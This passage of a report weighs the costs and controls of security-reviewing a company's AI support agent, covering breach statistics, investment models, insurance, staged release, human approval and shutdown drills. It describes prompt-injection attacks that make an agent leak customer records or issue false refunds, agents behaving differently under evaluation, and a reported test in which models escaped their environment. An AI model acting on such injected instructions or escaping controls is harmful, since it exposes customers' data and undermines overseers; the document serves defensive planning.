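SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) explains that the figures come from interviews about 602 organisations in 16 countries and 17 industries. All 602 had suffered a breach, so the study can't show how likely a breach is. IBM paid for the research and analysed it, and also sells security software.

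The report's figures for AI also need careful reading. IBM's (2026) press release gives an average cost of $6 million for breaches in which the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. The report's web page gives the same figure for attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. Neither figure measures the cost of a hijacked support agent. A more relevant finding is that over 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, though the sample included only companies that had already been breached. The most common causes, at 27% each, were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins, and badly configured cloud services. This supports spending review time on the systems around the model.

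The insurer Coalition had an average claim of $116,000 in 2025 and a yearly claims rate of 1.54% among more than 100,000 policyholders, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). IBM's average is 43 times as high, but it includes lost business, whereas insurers count what policyholders claim, including many small incidents.

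Company size also matters a lot. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that only 0.7% of claims from companies with less than $2 billion in revenue reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. The larger companies made 2% of the claims but accounted for 51% of the cost, and individual claims ranged from under $1,000 to over $500 million, according to the law firm MLT Aikins. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the insurer Chubb's average claim from US businesses with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled in 2025 to about $4.4 million, while claims from small and medium-sized companies stayed stable.

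For a software company with 1,000 employees, a $2 million leak would be worse than usual. The 5% estimate also looks high, since it is more than three times Coalition's claims rate for all cyber incidents across a whole company. It may be defensible for an agent that reads email from strangers, can open every customer record and can write to any address, but the security team should expect to have to justify it. If the company used Coalition's averages, its expected loss would be about $1,800 a year, and a $60,000 review could not pay for itself.

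Allianz Commercial believes that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure, because losses show up under cyber, directors' and general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

### The 37% rule

A review can pay for itself and still be too expensive, because a cheaper one might have achieved nearly as much. Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) presents the best-known model of this problem. In the model, *z* is the company's extra spending on security, *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds without that spending, and *S*(*z*, *v*) is the probability that an attack succeeds with it. *L* is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack.

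net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The expected loss without extra spending is *vL*. The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Where that happens depends on how quickly *S* falls, so Gordon and Loeb worked through two broad classes of function:

*S* = *v* ÷ (α*z* + 1)^β

*S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1)

Here α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both classes, each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend in either class never exceeds *vL* ÷ *e*, or about 37% of the expected loss, however productive the spending is.

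Without a review, the support agent's expected loss over three years is $300,000. The spending limit is 37% of that, or about $110,000, and the planned $150,000 exceeds it. The review as a whole still has a 20% return, but the last part of the spending probably saves less than it costs.

To see how much less, assume that spending $150,000 cuts the probability from 5% to 2%, as before, and that one of the two functions describes everything in between. (The first row of results below also assumes that β is 1.)

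| | Three-year spending | Yearly leak probability | Net gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned review | $150,000 | 2.0% | $30,000 |
| Best spending, first class | $73,000 | 2.9% | $54,000 |
| Best spending, second class | $99,000 | 2.7% | $37,000 |

The company could therefore look for the parts of the review that reduce the risk most cheaply. The access review and the resulting permission changes should come first, because they take about 110 staff hours, or $11,000, and close the most obvious route to all 50,000 records. The $30,000 cost of the external test then has to be justified by how much it would reduce the remaining risk.

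The 37% figure is a maximum, though some people misread it as a recommended budget. It assumes that the company cares only about average outcomes, faces a single threat over a single period, and couldn't be ruined by the loss. It also assumes that spending can lower an attack's chance of success but can't change how often attackers try or how much a breach costs. The assumption about breach costs fits agents badly, because narrowing an agent's access reduces both the probability of a leak and its possible size.

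The model also assumes that new spending has no fixed cost. A review has one, because someone must set up an isolated copy of the agent and explain the system to the testers before they can find anything. Gordon and Loeb note that a fixed cost *F* raises the best total spending by *F*. If about $40,000 of the support agent's budget is fixed, $150,000 no longer exceeds the limit.

*Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the result to many more functions. But in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a function that meets all the original conditions and for which the best amount to spend is close to 50% of the expected loss. By relaxing one technical condition, he got arbitrarily close to 100%. In his examples, a finite amount of money can remove nearly all of the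 weakness, and spending stays productive almost until that point. Some agent controls may work the same way. For example, a mail server that refuses every unlisted recipient closes one route almost completely, but a partial block on that route may be worth very little.

Willemson also points out that there's no reason to think Gordon and Loeb's functions describe any real system. The 37% rule is most useful as a reason to ask for a cheaper option.

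Under their second class of function, protecting an extremely vulnerable asset may cost so much that the company should spend nothing on protection. In their example, with *L* at $400,000, spending makes sense only if the chance of a successful attack is between roughly 10% and 70%. If an agent obeys nearly any malicious email, taking away its tools may likewise make more sense than paying to harden it.

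### Ranges instead of single numbers

An estimate such as "a 5% chance of a $2 million loss" sounds more exact than it is. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a widely used method, replaces such figures with ranges. An analyst estimates a range for how often a loss happens and another for how much it costs, and can split these further, for instance into how often attackers try and how often they succeed. A computer then picks values at random from the ranges, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times to show how often each outcome occurs.

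A version small enough to do by hand has three possible leak probabilities and three possible costs, all equally likely. They average 5% and $2 million. If the review always cuts the probability by 60%, the expected loss it avoids each year is:

| Yearly probability before the review | $0.5 million leak | $1.5 million leak | $4 million leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6,000 | $18,000 | $48,000 |
| 4% | $12,000 | $36,000 | $96,000 |
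| 9% | $27,000 | $81,000 | $216,000 |

The average of the nine is still $60,000, so the three-year return is still 20%. But only three of the nine reach the $50,000 a year that the review costs. The review is therefore more likely than not to lose money, which a single estimate would not show. Its average return is positive only because it is so valuable in the worst cases.

A full simulation would also randomize whether a leak happens. At a 5% annual risk, a company that skips the review still has about an 86% chance of going three years without a leak. Managers will therefore learn very little from three leak-free years about whether the money was well spent.

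If the ranges in the simulation are guesses, the results of 10,000 random draws are guesses too, though a smooth chart can make them look like measurements. The example also treats probability and cost as unrelated, but giving an agent wide access probably makes a leak both more likely and larger. Linking the two would make the worst cases more common in the results. For a decision this size, a nine-cell table and a frank discussion of the ranges may be enough.

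### When a test is worth its price

A security test doesn't make an agent safer until somebody acts on the results. Its value comes from the decisions it could change:

value of a test = expected payoff when the company decides after seeing the result − expected payoff of the best decision without it

Suppose the company believes there is a 20% chance that the support agent has a flaw that lets a stranger reach the whole customer database. The yearly chance of a leak is 21% with the flaw and 1% without it. The weighted average is the original 5%.

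In the first year, an agent without the flaw is worth $280,000 minus an expected loss of $20,000, or $260,000. An agent with the flaw is worth $280,000 minus $420,000, a loss of $140,000. The company can't tell which one it has, so launching without a review is worth $180,000 on average.

Now suppose the review would find the flaw three times out of four if it exists, and that fixing it costs little.

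| Outcome of the review | Chance | Decision | First-year payoff before the review's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no flaw | 80% | Launch | $260,000 |
| The review finds the flaw | 15% | Fix it, then launch | $260,000 |
| The review misses the flaw | 5% | Launch | −$140,000 |

The average is now $240,000, so the review is worth $60,000 in the first year. The review also lowers the average chance of a leak to 2%. This is the same improvement as before, but the calculation shows the conditions it depends on.

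If nobody could fix the flaw and the company's only choice was to cancel the launch, the review would be worth $21,000. The review would be worth nothing if the company would launch the agent on schedule and unchanged whatever the testers found. Before paying for a test, the security team should ask the agent's owner which result would make them change or delay the agent. If the owner can't name one, the company should spend the money on a security control instead.

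The same reasoning helps decide what to test. Everybody already expects some malicious email to fool the model, so demonstrating it again would change little. It is more useful to test whether the mail server would refuse an outside address, because nobody knows the answer and a failure would stop the launch. If the company has already decided to restrict the record lookup, there is no point in paying testers to attack the unrestricted version.

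A second test is usually worth less than the first. If the first test finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls from 20% to about 6%. An equally good second test would then be worth about $18,000 for each year the agent runs. It would be worth less if the same testers used the same methods, since they would probably miss the flaw again.

### What waiting costs

The return calculated above leaves out the cost of delay. Each week the launch slips costs the company about $5,400 of the agent's benefit but saves it a week of monitoring costs and risk, so the net cost is about $4,000. A little over seven weeks of real delay would cancel the $30,000 gain over three years.

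If the company needs six of the review's 12 weeks to set up the agent anyway, the review delays the launch by only six weeks and leaves a gain of about $6,000. Starting the review while developers are still building the agent could be worth more than negotiating a lower daily rate. Letting the agent draft replies for staff to send during the review could also be worth more, provided its access is narrow enough to qualify for the lighter checks.

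Employees may use unapproved AI tools rather than wait for approved ones. PYMNTS's *IBM Finds Improper Controls in 97% of AI-Related Data Breaches* describes the 2025 edition of IBM's study, in which heavy use of unapproved AI tools added $670,000 to the average cost of a breach. At Coalition's claims rate, that would add about $10,000 a year to the company's expected loss. This estimate is rough because the claims rate and the $670,000 come from very different groups of companies. Companies where staff use a lot of unapproved tools may also have weaker security in general, which would explain part of the $670,000.

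Even so, if support staff pasted customer emails into their own AI accounts while they waited for the review to finish, the review process would add risk.

### What insurance covers

Insurance can pay for part of a loss, but a company shouldn't assume that its cyber policy covers what an agent does. Most such policies respond to a security event, such as a break-in or an employee stealing data. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) explains that an agent can cause a loss without such an event, by using access the company gave it on purpose. The support agent could leak records this way. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that policy wording can also leave it unclear whether a prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System".

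Insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, and few have added exclusions, according to Claims Journal, which draws on interviews with executives at major companies and with analysts. QBE says its cyber policy still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to an ordinary cyber incident. Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions for cases where a failure in one widely used model causes losses at many companies at once, or where an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision. Some insurers may not regard the second case as a cyber event at all.

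Explicit exclusions have gone further in other kinds of insurance. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a study by the research organisation RAND of US insurers' regulatory filings. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. They apply to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Over 80% of US property and casualty policies use the standard forms, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. The definition, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, is broad enough to include the support agent, because it includes any model trained on data that can create content or responses. The insurer Berkley filed an exclusion for some specialty policies that applies to nearly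 everything a company does with AI, including training its employees to use it.

Some insurers sell cover made for AI. Munich Re's cover for companies that deploy AI includes hallucination, privacy violations and poor model performance, among other things. But the largest group in RAND's study neither covers nor excludes AI explicitly, so a policyholder may have a claim but would probably face a dispute over it.

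Observers disagree about how worrying this is. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that the concerns will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning it, and that explicit cover will grow as cyber insurance did. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), says that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it and that many companies have lost cover without noticing. Her company sells evidence to underwriters, so she benefits if they worry. For cyber policies, the evidence so far fits Abraham and Sharkey's view better, but a company whose own policy has the exclusion is still exposed.

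There's less public information on what insurers require. *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, describes a QBE add-on that covers fines under the EU AI Act only if the policyholder can show it complied with the Act's governance rules. A company that wants this cover needs records of its assessments, which a review produces anyway. Insurers have no common rule yet that makes testing an agent's security a condition of ordinary cyber cover.

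The company should describe two or three specific losses to its broker and ask for a written answer on which policy would cover each. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, notes that the insurer AXA XL has published four AI loss scenarios that involve different policies, without saying which policy would pay for which. For the support agent, the company could ask, "If a customer's email makes our agent use its own valid login to send other customers' records to a stranger, which policy pays?" It should also ask about false refunds that an employee approved.

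Good insurance lowers the review's financial return. If a policy paid $1.5 million of a $2 million leak, the company would bear only $500,000, and the review would save it $15,000 a year instead of $60,000. The three-year return would fall from +20% to −70%. The company still shouldn't skip the review, because the insurer may dispute the claim or raise the premium later, and a payout wouldn't restore customers' privacy. All the calculations here include harm to those customers only where it costs the company money.

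### Deciding without a known incident rate

These calculations depend on how often agents cause serious losses, which is largely unknown. RAND examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and found that 84% concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 60% were about intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Neither collection provides anything close to a yearly leak rate for support agents, and Claims Journal reports that insurers also have little claims history to use in setting prices. If a company's budget request puts the yearly chance of a leak at 5%, that figure is a guess, though perhaps a sensible one.

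The company only needs to know whether the probability of a leak is above or below the point where the decision changes, which is often easier to judge than the probability itself. The table gives this break-even point for the support agent over three years at four possible leak costs: Coalition's average claim, the cost in the running example, and IBM's global and US averages.

| Cost of one leak | The review pays if it cuts the yearly probability by more than | With the review, the agent pays if the remaining yearly probability is below |
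|---|---|---|
| $116,000 | 43 percentage points | 100% |
| $2 million | 2.5 percentage points | 11.5% |
| $4.99 million | 1 percentage point | 4.6% |
| $11.5 million | 0.4 percentage points | 2% |

If a leak would cost $2 million, the security team can agree that the agent is worth deploying even if they disagree about whether the remaining risk is 1% or 6%. Whether the review is worth paying for is less clear. Anyone who thinks the original agent had less than a 2.5% chance of a leak each year should reject the review on financial grounds, since even removing the risk entirely would save less than the review costs, while anyone who thinks the chance was 10% should approve it without much argument over the details. The team can then focus on evidence about which estimate is closer, such as how easily a test email gets the agent to open the wrong record.

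Break-even points are less helpful when the cost is as uncertain as the probability. Between the second and fourth rows, the highest acceptable risk falls from 11.5% to 2%, and 2% is the risk the company expects to remain after the review. If a leak could cost $11.5 million, the agent is barely worth deploying, and the cheapest remedy is probably to limit it to fewer records.

Calculations based on averages also work only for losses the company can absorb. If a single leak could bankrupt the company, a good average over many hypothetical years won't protect it, so it should limit the possible damage before calculating the return.

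## Deciding on release, and when to review again

By week 12 the company has the evidence it paid for and has to decide whether to release the support agent. A one-hour meeting should be enough if everyone has read the same short set of documents beforehand:

- the agent's inventory entry and a list of its live permissions, checked that week
- the findings of the access review and the security test, with the retest results
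- a note of anything the vendor couldn't show
- the estimated cost of the remaining risk, and the point at which the agent stops being worthwhile
- the data protection assessment
- the result of the shutdown drill

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, rates the strength of each control from 0 to 4. A missing control scores 0, one that people carry out by hand scores 1, one that exists mostly on paper scores 2, and one that software enforces scores 3. A control scores 4 if the company can also monitor it and reconstruct its decisions. Sure wants at least a 3 in every high-risk area before launch.

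The mail server's limit on recipients scores 3, while an instruction in the agent's prompt scores 2 at best. Refund approval is harder to score because the payment system requires someone to click "approve", but reading the request first is a manual control, which scores 1. Sure's cases are illustrations and nobody has tested the threshold, but the scale makes it harder to present a policy document as a working control.

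### Who decides and who accepts the risk

The head of customer support owns the agent and makes the case for release. The security lead then describes what could still go wrong. Neither should make the final decision, because the support team gets credit for a launch, while security is blamed if there is a leak.

Someone with authority over a loss that large should decide on release. For the support agent, the chief operating officer is a better choice than a manager who couldn't approve a $2 million expense. The decision-maker accepts the residual risk in writing, for example: "I accept an estimated 2% yearly chance of a leak costing about $2 million, and refund losses of up to $2,000 a day. This acceptance ends after 12 months, or earlier if the agent changes."

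The meeting can end in four ways:

| Outcome | When it fits | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The controls work and the remaining risk is acceptable | The signed acceptance and its end date |
| Approve with limits | The agent is safe enough for part of the job | The permitted actions, and the conditions for adding more |
| Return for fixes | A control failed, or important evidence is missing | The failed test, who will fix it and what the retest must show |
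| Refuse | The remaining risk exceeds the benefit and no affordable fix would change that | The reason, and any simpler way to do the job |

If the company decides not to release the agent, a simpler change may still help the support team. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping steps that add little. A web form that checks the order date and pays standard refunds might handle much of the work without a language model.

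Suppose the fix for merged tickets works in the support agent's retest, and staff approve only 3 of 30 false refund requests, compared with 6 of 9 before. The chief operating officer then approves the agent with limits.

### Should agents do sensitive work at all?

Official advice conflicts with part of this plan. According to CISA (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners released guidance on May 1 advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One partner, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, was still revising its edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in September. OpenAI's guide is more permissive and allows a team to consider expanding an agent's capabilities as evidence accumulates that the limits on it work.

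The agencies' main reason is that companies can't yet test agents well enough. Agents may behave differently during evaluation, and small changes in wording can alter test results. The agencies think these gaps make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. They also wrote partly for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, whose failures can harm the public. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* gives another reason for caution in its headline and reports the directorate's call for controls in the harness.

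OpenAI puts more weight on limits outside the model, which can hold even when the model makes a mistake or someone manipulates it. Its concern about driving people to less governed tools supports the same view. OpenAI earns more when companies give agents more to do, so it has a commercial interest in this view. The agencies are also biased, because people will blame them for a breach they didn't warn about but not for the $280,000 a year that a cautious company didn't earn.

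The two sides are closer than the sentence about low-risk tasks suggests, because the same guidance recommends deploying agents in phases and increasing their access and autonomy over time. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described lower-risk uses as the place to start before expanding, even though it was responding to a test in which OpenAI's models had escaped their environment and got into another company's systems.

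The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), another of the six agencies, followed in August with interim guidance for organisations that run agents with real autonomy. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the NCSC tells these organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing technical controls, and not to rely on the model's built-in safety features. OpenAI and the agencies also agree on narrow access, enforced limits, human approval for high-impact actions and a tested way to stop the agent.

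OpenAI and the agencies still disagree about whether a company's own evidence is good enough today to justify sensitive work. The agencies' doubts are convincing where safety depends on the model. The refund attack worked in 3% of attempts, and a cleverer email might succeed much more often. Their doubts are weaker for a mail server that refuses every unlisted address, because it does so however the email is worded. OpenAI's approach therefore seems reasonable when enforced limits block the worst outcomes. If only the model's judgement or an employee's attention can prevent those outcomes, a company should follow the agencies.

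The narrowed support agent passes this test, but customer records are still sensitive data. The decision record should state that the company is departing from the agencies' advice and explain why.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Both sides support gradual expansion, and Sure suggests that most companies begin with agents that only retrieve information or prepare actions for a person to approve. The support agent could go through four stages. The example figures below assume 200 tickets and 20 refund requests a day.

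| Stage | What the agent may do | Move forward when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts only | Write replies that an employee copies and sends | 1,000 drafts contain no other customer's data, and a second employee finds at most 2 serious errors in a sample of 200 | Any draft contains another customer's data; the company then switches the agent off |
| 2. Sending with approval | Send replies and submit refunds once an employee approves each one | 1,000 more replies meet the same standard, and staff catch at least 27 of 30 planted false refund requests | A sample of 200 contains more than 4 serious errors |
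| 3. Replies unaided | Send routine replies alone; an employee still approves every refund | A second employee disagrees with at most 5 of 500 refund requests for $50 or less | Staff miss more than 6 of 30 planted requests, or a sample of 200 replies contains more than 4 serious errors |
| 4. Small refunds unaided | Pay refunds of up to $50, once per customer per month and up to $500 a day in total | No further stage planned | Wrong refunds exceed $500 in a month, or a test refund gets past a limit |

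At any stage, the company switches the agent off if another customer's data appears in a reply.

These samples leave some uncertainty, since two serious errors in 200 replies are still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The check for other customers' data covers all 1,000 drafts because software can search them for account numbers and addresses, so a person needs to read only the matches.

The company shouldn't promote the agent just because staff keep approving its work. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving instead of growing trust. The conditions in the table therefore use a second employee's checks and planted requests, which also provide some evidence of how good the approvals are.

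Stage 4 goes beyond what the testers examined, because a person approved every refund in their version. Before it begins, the payment system has to enforce the new limits, and the testers have to try to bypass them. The agent could then lose at most $500 a day without any human decision, or about $15,000 in a month if nobody noticed. An attacker would need at least ten customer accounts to take $500 in a day.

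OpenAI calls this kind of check an expansion gate. Before giving an agent more reach, the team documents how it could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. Each expansion should need the same signature as the original release, but the employee on duty should be able to reverse it alone, so that a misbehaving agent can be restricted without waiting for a meeting.

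### Human approval as a control

Approval makes most sense for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo, such as paying money, deleting records or emailing sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

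*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple scheme in which software blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. For the support agent, the software would block an email to an unlisted address, allow a lookup of the current customer's order, and leave a $150 refund for an employee to decide. Commercial products have similar tiers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a person can confirm an action or take over and change its details first.

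What approvers see on the screen matters a great deal. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

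They had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the approver sees | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
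| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People clearly made better decisions when they had more information. Rearranging that information may also have helped, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The refund screen should show the original email, the order history, earlier refunds to that customer, the exact amount and the account that will receive it. The approval should cover only those details, so if the agent changes the amount, it has to ask again. A refusal also has to cover other ways of reaching the same result, or the agent may issue a goodwill credit instead.

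Sure gives a useful test for an approval rule. A finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment, but company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The system should hold the payment, then release it once the right person approves it. Testing both steps shows that the rule responds to the approval and doesn't block everything.

Too many requests for review can also weaken oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about 500. The second system's reviewer may be clicking without reading by the three-hundredth routine request, even though asking more often seems safer.

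The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

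Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where nothing of their own was at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that people who judged every action blocked about 60% of those seven, while an automated reviewer blocked about 54%. The automated check's large lead in Anthropic's study may therefore not hold when the reviewer has to know what the user wanted.

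Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. Those who did saw fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for. Fewer requests evidently aren't enough if people still approve the wrong ones.

Some users respond to too many requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do. (Some reports involved both.)

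These results are a reason not to keep the support agent in stage 2 for long. At 33 seconds each, approving 200 replies takes almost two hours a day, and one person would pass 50 approvals before the end of the morning. The company could divide the work so that nobody handles more than 40 a day. Approving 20 refunds takes only about 11 minutes. In stage 4, if 14 of the 20 are small, an employee has six left to judge and can reasonably take longer over each.

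### The shutdown drill

Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials are separate acts, as the access review showed, and the company has to try both before launch.

The vendor's support desk closes at weekends, so a realistic drill would take place on a Saturday, with whoever is on call using only the company's own controls. It would use the test copy, invented customers and a ticket that the agent is halfway through.

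| Step | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Stop sending tickets to the agent | No new task starts within five minutes |
| Stop the task under way | No further reply leaves, and no refund in the queue goes through |
| Disable the agent's account | It can't get a new token |
| Try a token issued just before the shutdown | Every system refuses it, at the latest when its 15 minutes are up |
| Work out what the agent did in its last hour | The log shows every record, email and refund |
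| Hand the open tickets to staff | Customers get answers without the agent |

The company sets the five-minute limit. If the old token works until it expires, someone has to decide whether 15 more minutes of access to one customer's record is acceptable. For a payment agent it probably isn't, and the payment system would need to reject the token immediately.

The company should repeat the drill at least once a year, because the agent's risk score depends on staff being able to go back to answering the email themselves. That may stop being true once the support team has shrunk or new employees have never done the job without the agent.

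OpenAI recommends practising two scenarios in particular before giving an agent broad autonomy: a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data. It also recommends writing down who responds and what has to happen before the agent resumes. NIST, NSA and CISA advise building ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, and defining in advance what counts as an incident or a near miss. Whoever restarts the support agent should first confirm that the fault is fixed and that the old credentials no longer work.

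### What reopens the review

The signed acceptance covers the agent that the testers examined. Some changes make it a different agent:

| Change | Why it matters | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | It may form a leak path with an existing tool | Access review of the tool and its risky pairs; new attacks |
| New data | The agent has more to leak | Permission checks, disclosure tests and the data protection assessment |
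| More autonomy | A person no longer checks the action | Tests of the limits that replace the person; a new signed acceptance |
| New model version | It may fall for attacks that the old one resisted | All saved attacks and a set of ordinary tickets |
| Altered connector | It may have gained new actions or destinations | Comparison with the approved list; forbidden requests sent directly |
| Incident or near miss | A control failed or came close to failing | Tests of that control on every agent that uses it |

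A near miss could be a day when the mail server refuses 40 of the agent's emails to outside addresses. No data gets out, but only one control prevents a leak, and somebody should find out why the agent kept trying to send them.

Some of these changes happen unannounced. A short program can compare the agent's live tools, permissions and model version with the approved list every night and alert the security team to any difference. It won't detect a change that the vendor hides, so the contract requires the vendor to give notice of changes.

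Regression tests, which the team saves and reruns after each change, keep most of these repeats small. The support agent's set would include the attacks from the external test, the forbidden requests to the database, mail server and payment system, and about 100 ordinary tickets. It should also include requests that the controls should allow, such as a properly approved refund. After any real incident, the team adds the attack involved to the set.

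In the yearly budget, a repeat review costs about $1,000 in model usage and staff time, compared with $60,000 for the first. Reviewing a new tool costs more than a repeat because no saved test covers it.

The team should decide in advance how much worse a result has to be before the team acts on it. The refund attack first worked in 9 of 300 attempts. If it works in 12 of 300 attempts on a new model, the difference could easily be chance. If it works in 20 or more, the new model is probably more vulnerable to the attack.

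If the new model does worse on the refund attack, the company can't keep using the old one. It can, however, move the agent back from stage 4 to stage 3 on the day the model changes and have an employee approve every refund until the agent passes a retest.

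## What security teams do in practice, and what incidents show

The support agent's review goes further than most companies do. Recent surveys suggest that many organisations now check AI tools before launch, but few test them under attack or regularly practise shutting them down. Published incidents show that some of these gaps matter, though a pre-launch review would have prevented fewer of the incidents than one might hope.

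### Which practices companies have adopted

Companies that sell agent security pay for many of the surveys, so it's best to start with organisations that don't sell it. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) covers checks before launch, and the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) uses a representative sample. ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, asks about shutdowns. It sells AI security training and credentials, but not security controls. VentureBeat, a technology news site that also runs a conference on agent security, published *The agent security gap*.

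IBM sells security software, but its yearly breach study is one of the few that cover adversarial testing. The 2025 figure below comes from Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, and the 2026 figure comes from the same magazine's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

| Practice | Share | What respondents reported | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before launch | 64% | "A process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deployment | World Economic Forum: 804 people in 92 countries; published January 2026 |
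| IT approval before launch | 38% | The organisation requires it for AI | IBM's 2026 study: 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 |
| Any security practices for AI | 24% | Practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI | DSIT and the Home Office: UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI; August to December 2025 |
| Separate identities | 32% | Every agent has its own managed identity with limited access | VentureBeat: 107 companies with more than 100 employees; June 2026 |
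| Adversarial testing | Under 25% | The organisation tests its AI models under attack | IBM's 2025 study: 600 organisations that had a breach |
| Runtime monitoring | 47% | The company observes what its agents do | VentureBeat, same survey |
| Isolation | 30% | The company runs its highest-risk agents in sandboxes | VentureBeat, same survey |
| Shutdown plan | 12% | A documented process for stopping or overriding AI, with regular tests | ISACA: over 3,400 professionals; 2026 |

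The rise from 37% to 64% in a year is real progress, but the 64% probably overstates how many companies review agents. The question covers all AI tools, and a one-page form would count as a process. The figure also combines the 40% of organisations that repeat the assessment with the 24% that do it once. The respondents include academics and public officials as well as executives, according to AB magazine, and people who answer a cybersecurity survey probably care about the subject more than most. In IBM's study, the share of organisations that require IT approval fell from 45% to 38% over the year.

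The figures on agent inventories come from vendors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) is based on a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, commissioned by Token Security, according to The Paypers. *Global CISO Insights 2026*, from Okta, which sells identity tools, reports that fewer than half of more than 300 security executives were confident that they knew where their agents were. The 82% is less alarming than it sounds, because a single unknown agent puts a company in that group, and a company that finds one has at least looked.

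Estimates of how many companies give each agent a separate identity also differ. In VentureBeat's survey, 69% of companies had some agents that shared credentials. In a survey by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for the security company Cequence, 54.5% of respondents enforced a unique identity for each agent, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). Lagonsin's *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (2026) reports that the 202 respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

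The EMA survey's most useful result is that 94% of respondents were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% enforced least privilege. Only 34.2% checked authorisation when an agent acted, and companies rarely reviewed an agent's access after approving it. Cequence has a commercial interest in this gap, but the same respondents gave both answers. A reviewer who is told that an agent's access is "already locked down" should ask for a demonstration that a forbidden request is blocked.

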